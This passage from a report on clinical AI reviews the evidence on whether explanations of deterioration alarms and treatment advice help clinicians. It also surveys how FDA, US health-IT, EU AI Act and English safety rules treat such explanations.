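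Staff are more likely to learn something from a display if it shows information they haven't seen together, such as a slow rise in pulse across three shifts or a blood result that arrived after the ward round. But a graph of the readings might work just as well as an attribution, and it wouldn't depend on the attribution being faithful.

### When the model is wrong

Supporters often argue that explanations protect patients from a model's mistakes, because a clinician who sees a bad reason will reject the advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this idea directly.

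In this randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some cases, they also saw an AI model's estimates. Half of the clinicians received explanations with these estimates, which were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

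Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of help.

| Model shown | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the explanations recovered about two of the 11 lost points. This improvement could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points.

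The heat maps revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, which should have made a clinician suspicious. An explanation can point to a real flaw in a model and still fail to prevent the error. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Here, they had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it reflected age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut.

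A ranking of vital signs lists the model's inputs by name, so staff might spot a fault more easily than on a heat map. If "age" came first for every patient over 80, a nurse might well object. But the ranking would still look sensible if the model had other faults, such as giving far too much weight to respiratory rate. The experiment used written cases and X-rays, so its figures don't carry over to ward alarms. Even so, a hospital shouldn't count on explanations as its main protection against a biased model.

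Studies of medical images have also found that the prediction helps more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of what had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice, because the neurosurgeons always saw the map last.

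Explanations can improve clinicians' average accuracy while making them more likely to accept a model's mistakes. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists diagnosed more accurately with heat maps than with an unexplained model, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong.

### Following advice on treatment

Treatment decisions in intensive care are harder to study because experts often disagree about the right dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much AI advice changed the doses doctors chose. The study asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis.

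Each doctor treated some patients without help, some after seeing the doses other doctors had given, and some after seeing a dose suggested by a system called AI Clinician. The suggestion appeared either alone or with a list of the five "most important" inputs. The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no help, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way. The explanation therefore had no detectable influence beyond that of the suggestion.

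The list was a weak form of explanation. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. The list ranked the inputs on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so it mostly described how typical the patient was. It didn't measure how much each input changed the recommended dose, and several doctors found the chosen inputs physiologically implausible. A better explanation might have influenced the doctors more, but without a known correct dose, more influence wouldn't necessarily have meant better decisions.

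Doctors who rated the explanations as useful on a questionnaire didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than the other doctors did. Studies that only measure clinicians' preferences may therefore reveal little about how explanations affect their decisions.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used the same AI Clinician but asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they decided. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions and more likely to see the AI as useful, but didn't appear to change how often their choices agreed with its advice. Some clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and others accepted part of its advice every time. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, for example by following one part of a recommendation and adjusting or delaying another.

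Negotiation, in which clinicians follow only part of a model's plan, may be good judgement, but it produces a treatment that nobody has evaluated. Even if the full plan would reduce deaths, part of it might not. A nurse could also partly follow a deterioration alarm, by repeating the observations but not calling the team. Researchers who recorded only whether the nurse "accepted" the alarm would miss this. Extra confidence has a drawback too, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong decision has less reason to reconsider it.

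*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 doctors looked while treating a mannequin, to find out whether doctors use explanations to catch dangerous advice. A screen showed a suggested dose, either safe or unsafe, with four kinds of explanation. The doctors looked at the screen an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones, and almost all of the extra looks went to the suggested dose. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in the unsafe scenarios and 75 times in the safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

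Doctors probably recognise a dangerous dose by comparing it with what they would have given, and they may not need an explanation to do that. A deterioration score is harder to judge this way, because few clinicians would have their own figure to compare with a predicted risk of 41%.

AI advice can influence doctors even in a realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which also used a physical simulation, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Doctors whose first dose was far from the group's average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital can't easily identify in advance which staff most need protection from it.

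### Persuading staff or helping them choose

An explanation can make every alarm more convincing or help staff tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are true. The table shows how often staff might call the rapid response team with each of three displays.

| Display | Calls after the 100 true alarms | Calls after the 900 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 300 |
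| Explanation that makes all alarms more convincing | 80 | 390 |
| Explanation that helps staff tell them apart | 80 | 210 |

Staff might like both explanations equally, and with either one they reach ten more patients who are deteriorating. But the persuasive explanation also causes 90 extra visits to patients who don't need them, while the other prevents 90 such visits. Persuasion does less harm when a model is usually right, as some diagnostic tools are, than when most of its alarms are false.

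Some evidence suggests that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people. In the prescribing study, Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-medical experiment in which explanations increased the influence of AI advice, and poor explanations did so about as much as good ones.

The best way to detect this effect is to give some clinicians a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this in ten cases, by matching the contributions to the wrong inputs without telling the doctors. If these shuffled explanations helped doctors as much as the real ones, the content of the explanations couldn't be the reason. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that persuades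 people to accept all advice will look successful.

Explanations can also take up time, though how much depends on the display. In the prescribing study, doctors took 83 seconds per case with an explanation and 79 seconds without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A five-item list is quick to read, but seven of the 15 participants in the heart-failure study thought the table of counterfactuals took too long. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) suggests that some staff need a lot of time to understand a model and build trust in it. They would have to do this in training, because studying a chart when a patient is struggling to breathe delays the examination.

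An explanation is most likely to help when it points to something staff can check quickly, such as an outdated respiratory rate that a nurse can recount. Recounting is worthwhile even if the attribution is imperfect, because it takes a minute and can't hurt the patient. Treating the value that the explanation highlights is riskier, as the cardiologist's warning about transfusions illustrates.

### Trials of deterioration alerts

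The most encouraging recent result comes from CONCERN, an early warning system based on how nurses record their work. It estimates nurses' level of concern from signs such as withholding a scheduled drug, and shows the whole team a green, yellow or red score. In a 2025 study summarised by the website Patient Safety Solutions, patients whose teams saw the score were a third less likely to die, had 11.2% shorter stays, and were a quarter more likely to be moved to intensive care.

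CONCERN deliberately uses the signal that Yang and colleagues warned about in other models. A nurse's worry can still be valuable to a doctor who hasn't heard about it. The study compared care with and without the score, so it can't show what any explanation contributed, but it suggests that a simple coloured score can help if it gives some team members information they lacked.

The evidence for TREWS, an American sepsis alert, is less direct. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. They may have responded faster on quieter wards or when the diagnosis was more obvious, so response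 speed may not explain the whole difference.

To measure the effect of explanations alone, a trial would have to compare the same alarms with and without them, and it would need to be large. Suppose staff review 60% of deteriorating patients within half an hour of an alarm, and an explanation raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 1,470 true alarms in each group. If one alarm in ten is true, they would have to study more than 29,000 alarms across both groups. A simulation could be much smaller, because researchers can choose how many of the patients are deteriorating. It could also include wrong alarms and shuffled explanations, which would be hard to justify on a real ward.

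### Explanations written by language models

A developer could also give the attributions and the patient's chart to a language model and ask for a short paragraph. Nine of the participants Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history, and a paragraph can combine this with the latest readings.

The danger is that a language model can write a plausible medical explanation without using the attributions at all. For the patient described earlier, whose predicted risk was 0.41, respiratory rate contributed most, followed by pulse and systolic pressure, while temperature slightly lowered the risk. The table shows checks of four statements that a language model might make about this patient.

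| Statement | Comparison with the attributions |
|---|---|
| Fast breathing is the largest contributor | Correct |
| Falling blood pressure adds to the risk | Pressure adds to the risk, but only the chart can show whether it is falling |
| The raised temperature adds to the risk | Wrong, because temperature lowers the predicted risk slightly |
| The pattern suggests sepsis | Unsupported, because the attributions don't identify a cause |

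All four statements would sound reasonable to a doctor. The third is the most misleading, because fever usually is a bad sign and few readers would question it. The fourth may be the most influential, because it turns a list of inputs into a diagnosis. If the doctor then gives antibiotics for sepsis to a patient who is bleeding, the paragraph will have caused harm that a bar chart probably wouldn't have.

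None of the deterioration models described earlier came with explanatory paragraphs of this kind, and the experiments above tested lists, charts and heat maps. This work therefore provides no evidence that such paragraphs match the attributions behind them or improve decisions. A developer who wants to use such paragraphs should publish a comparison of each statement with the attributions for a large sample of patients, including false alarms.

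Developers could add a quick test based on the shuffling in the insulin study. They would swap the contributions of respiratory rate and temperature, then have the language model write the paragraph again. If the new paragraph still attributed the risk to fast breathing, the language model would be relying on its medical knowledge instead of the attributions. A paragraph that passed this test would still misdescribe the deterioration model if the attributions were unfaithful to it. A fixed sentence with blanks for the vital sign, the reading and the time would be duller but much easier to verify.

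### Is an explanation necessary at the bedside?

Ghassemi and colleagues see current explanation methods as tools for auditing, and argue that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead of explanations of individual predictions. The experiments give this position considerable support, since heat maps failed to protect clinicians from biased models. Ordinary testing can expose a bad model. Azamfirei and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model in 38,455 hospital stays. It found that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alarms were true, which no chart of one patient's inputs could have shown.

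Doctors already prescribe many drugs because trials have shown that they help, even if nobody fully understands how. The doctors in the prescribing study seemed to share this attitude, since they rated randomised trials as more important than observational evidence when deciding whether to use an AI system.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a model's accuracy can change when it moves to another hospital or when the hospital changes how it records blood tests. One good trial therefore doesn't show that the model will be accurate elsewhere or later. A nurse deciding whether to wake the registrar also needs to know about one patient, and validation only measures average accuracy across many.

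Those who consider explanation necessary argue that clinicians are professionally responsible for their decisions and so must be able to give reasons for them. On this view, "the computer raised an alarm" isn't a reason a doctor can offer to a colleague or a grieving family. An emergency doctor interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues said staff would be "nervous" if a model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why.

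The argument for explanations is strongest when staff disagree. A junior doctor in the Australian interviews feared that AI scores would become "bargaining chips" between teams, because people trust a number on a screen more than someone's intuition. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score needs a way to challenge it. If the display shows that the model used a nine-hour-old blood pressure reading, the nurse can raise an objection that a doctor can't easily dismiss.

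But a ranking isn't a good reason just because nurses need one. If the ranking is unfaithful, a nurse who cites it unknowingly gives a false account of the alarm. In the example of the old blood pressure, the useful information was the time stamp, which can be shown without an attribution method. The nurse can also justify a call without understanding the network, by citing the validation result that one in five of these alarms in this hospital is followed by a serious event, and their own observation that the patient looked worse on examination.

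Staff tend to judge a tool by how well it has worked for them. Eleven of the 14 Australian participants said that trust grows with repeated use and accurate predictions. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, based on interviews with 15 emergency doctors and rapid response nurses, reports a similar finding for a sepsis alert called Sepsis Watch. But staff learn slowly from their own experience when events are rare. A nurse who receives two alarms a week, one in ten of them true, will see only about ten true alarms in a year. The hospital can combine the results from every ward and tell staff how the alarms turned out.

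How much a clinician needs to understand also depends on what the model is used for. One senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that they would trust such a tool to list the patients they should see, but not to choose a drug or a dose. For an alarm that only prompts a visit, validation is probably enough, because the clinician takes responsibility for the examination that follows. There is a stronger case for providing explanations when the model recommends a treatment.

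It is also stronger when staff rely on a low score to leave a patient alone, as in the proposal by Tóth and colleagues to let stable patients sleep through the night, because no examination follows that could catch the model's mistake. Displays that explain only the alarms don't help here, because a patient whom the model wrongly rates as safe never triggers one.

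## Do regulators expect clinicians to be able to check the model?

None of the main American, European or English rules requires that a clinician be able to recompute a score, which could take months by hand for a deep model. American law comes closest, but under it a clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation matters only in deciding whether software is regulated as a medical device. Under the regulator's current interpretation, deterioration alarms are regulated as devices, so their developers face rules that focus on accuracy, labelling and the risk of misreading.

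### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out the Act's four conditions:

- *Input.* The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from systems that measure the body, such as an electrocardiogram.
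- *Information.* It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- *Recommendation.* It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- *Independent review.* Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions remains a device, and its developer usually has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. A company can therefore sell a model that clinicians cannot check at the bedside, if it meets the device rules.

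The conditions don't define "basis" or mention alarms, risk scores or neural networks. Those details come from FDA guidance, which doesn't bind developers or courts. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the 2022 guidance added requirements to the recommendation condition that aren't in the statute.

### Alarms and risk scores in 2022 and 2026

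The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table compares the two versions, using the transcript in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* for the 2022 version.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical alarm | Fails the recommendation and independent-review conditions | Fails the independent-review condition |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Always fails the recommendation condition | No blanket rule, and the FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules |
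| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
| Deterioration alert from hourly oxygen and pulse readings | Device | Device |

The revision changed little for alarms. The 2022 guidance gave the FDA two grounds for treating an alarm as a device, because it objected to time-critical software under both the recommendation condition and the independent-review condition. The revision dropped the first ground and kept the second. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as moving the objection from one condition to the other, but the FDA's slides, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), already note under independent review that the use "can't be time-critical".

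The first 2026 version, issued on 6 January, also left in a reference to time-critical decisions under the recommendation condition. A commentary in the National Law Review suggested this was an oversight, and the FDA deleted the reference on 29 January.

The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of its recommendation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This bias can lead staff to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

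The FDA's reasoning depends on how urgent the situation is as well as on the model. Any nurse could check the sum behind a program that calculated NEWS2 and called for an emergency response, but the FDA's objection to urgent alarms would seem to cover that program too, unless a separate policy for simple software exempted it. Making a deterioration model easier to understand therefore wouldn't by itself remove it from device regulation.

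The FDA's treatment of risk scores changed more. In 2022, the FDA counted any "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, so software that produced one failed the recommendation condition. The 2026 guidance omits that sentence. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions.

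Whether this leniency applies can depend on how far ahead a program predicts. In one FDA example, it covers a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also covers a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care.

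Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". Its examples suggest a broad meaning, since they include a program that predicts heart-failure admissions from daily readings. A ward model that predicts deterioration within a day falls well within that meaning.

The 2026 guidance may help some of these models meet the input condition. The FDA now states that routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally don't form a "pattern". TEWS uses one set of values for every eight hours, so it might qualify even though a model fed hourly readings would not. But the boundary is uncertain, because the FDA treats repeated troponin tests over 24 hours as a pattern. A model that raised urgent alarms would still fail the independent-review condition.

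### Would a ranking reveal the "basis"?

A ranking could matter more for software that supports non-urgent decisions. The FDA recommends that the developer of such software identify its users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and tested. It also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

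In one of its examples, the FDA comes close to asking for feature importance. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its users have enough time to consider them. It still fails the independent-review condition because of a combination of three problems. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and provides nothing to help clinicians understand the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

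A list of attributions for the individual patient could supply those key variables. A feature-importance ranking averaged over thousands of patients probably couldn't, because it doesn't describe this particular recommendation. Even the patient's own list would fix only one of the program's three faults, because it wouldn't show whether the training data included similar patients or whether a blood pressure reading was newly measured or carried forward from the previous shift.

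The FDA's discussion of independent review doesn't include a test of whether such a list is faithful to the model. It mentions usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand a display but not that the display describes the model correctly. An unfaithful list arguably fails the statute anyway, because a clinician who reads it isn't reviewing the basis of the recommendation. This argument is an inference from the word "basis", and the FDA hasn't taken that position.

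Commentators sometimes oversimplify the rule. Another article in the National Law Review advises companies to expect device regulation if their software "obscures its logic". This advice suits a program that lists treatment options, but the developer of a deterioration alarm could wrongly conclude that revealing the logic is enough to avoid device regulation. The FDA has also relaxed its position on logic, which it now gives only as an example of what a developer's summary could include.

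### What authorised products disclose

The FDA cleared eCARTv5 as a device on 21 June 2024 because it found the software "substantially equivalent" to CLEWICU, a product already on the market that predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care. The application also cited PeraTrend, whose Rothman Index also scores patients' condition. Deterioration software therefore has an established route to the American market, although eCARTv5 isn't a deep sequence model.

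The public summary of the clearance, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, covers accuracy in detail. In a prospective test on 205,946 admissions, the AUROC was 0.828. The high-risk threshold flagged 33.7% of the scores recorded in the day before death or transfer to intensive care. That was about five percentage points lower than in the earlier test on past records, but the share of alarms that were correct was the same.

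The summary doesn't describe any attribution, ranking or other explanation of why a patient's score is high. Clinicians see the score, its trend and the observed odds of deterioration at that level. The odds show that a score of 97, the high-risk threshold, doesn't mean a 97% risk. The program also ignores monitor readings until a health professional confirms them, which protects against some faulty inputs.

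The device rules for this type of product don't require an explanation for each patient either. The developer has to describe the algorithm to the FDA, test it on independent data and report its sensitivity and the share of its alarms that are true. The labelling has to include expected performance, the "key assumptions made during calculation of the output" and guidance on interpretation. A general ranking could accompany those assumptions but wouldn't replace them.

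The closest requirement to testing an explanation is a study of how people use the device, which must evaluate "the risk of misinterpretation of device output". If a display included a ranking, that study could test whether nurses mistook it for a list of causes. The eCARTv5 summary cites such testing but gives no results.

*eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, the developer's entry in a public registry run by the Coalition for Health AI, gives little more detail about explanation. It tells clinicians to review the score, the trend and "contextual information", but doesn't specify what that information is.

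DeepCARS is a closer test of how regulators treat deep models. Gullapalli reports in *VUNO's cardiac arrest risk monitoring system gains EU and UK certification* (2025) that DeepCARS obtained European and British certification as a medical device. The FDA had given it "breakthrough device" status in 2023 and was still reviewing it in May 2025. Cho and colleagues describe no explanation on the dashboard in their study. If the certified version has none either, European and British certification doesn't require one.

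### Disclosure in American health records

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified electronic health record systems. The federal health-IT office issued the final rule in December 2023. Since the start of 2025, these developers have had to give users access to a set of "source attributes", including a tool's purpose, output, input features, training data and test results. People often compare this information to a nutrition label or call it a model card.

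The rule applies to the companies that make the certified systems. It doesn't require a nurse to read the information or a hospital to explain an alarm. A feature-importance ranking wouldn't satisfy it, because the ranking can omit some inputs and doesn't describe the training data or the tests. A company could disclose every attribute without explaining any of the model's predictions.

In December 2025, the same office proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements. The proposal alone doesn't cancel them, but a hospital should check whether a final rule has done so before relying on the disclosures.

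### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to requiring models to be understandable. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, which generally includes software that warns of deterioration. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make such a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals.

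The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" make it hard to read this as requiring a ranking with every alarm.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, "correctly interpret" its output and override it. The Act mentions interpretation tools as one way to help them do this. A ranking could be such a tool, but providing one shouldn't count as compliance by itself, because an unfaithful ranking could lead staff to misinterpret the output. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

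Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation, but it probably doesn't cover most ward alarms. It applies to decisions that significantly affect people and are based on systems listed in Annex III, whereas medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a deterioration model used for that purpose could be covered.

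Where Article 86 applies, the hospital owes the patient "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. A ranking of vital signs wouldn't meet this duty, because it describes the model's output and omits the doctor's decision. A better explanation would be that an alarm prompted an examination, the doctor found signs of sepsis, and those findings led to the transfer.

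The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws, including the law on medical devices. Until these duties apply, hospitals can't assume that a certified deterioration model meets Articles 13 and 14.

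### Clinical safety in England

England's health service has two mandatory standards for health software, in addition to the rules on medical devices: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software. Each organisation appoints a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keeps a log of hazards, and writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable.

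Neither standard prescribes a method for explaining predictions. For a deterioration model, the hazards could include a missed patient, an outdated blood pressure reading, or a nurse who trusts a low score over their own concern. A manufacturer might propose a ranking of vital signs as a safeguard against one of these, but DCB0129 requires manufacturers to verify that their safety measures work, and doctors' approval of the display wouldn't be enough. In the Michigan experiment, heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, so a safety officer would have good reason to ask for a test that includes wrong predictions before accepting the ranking.
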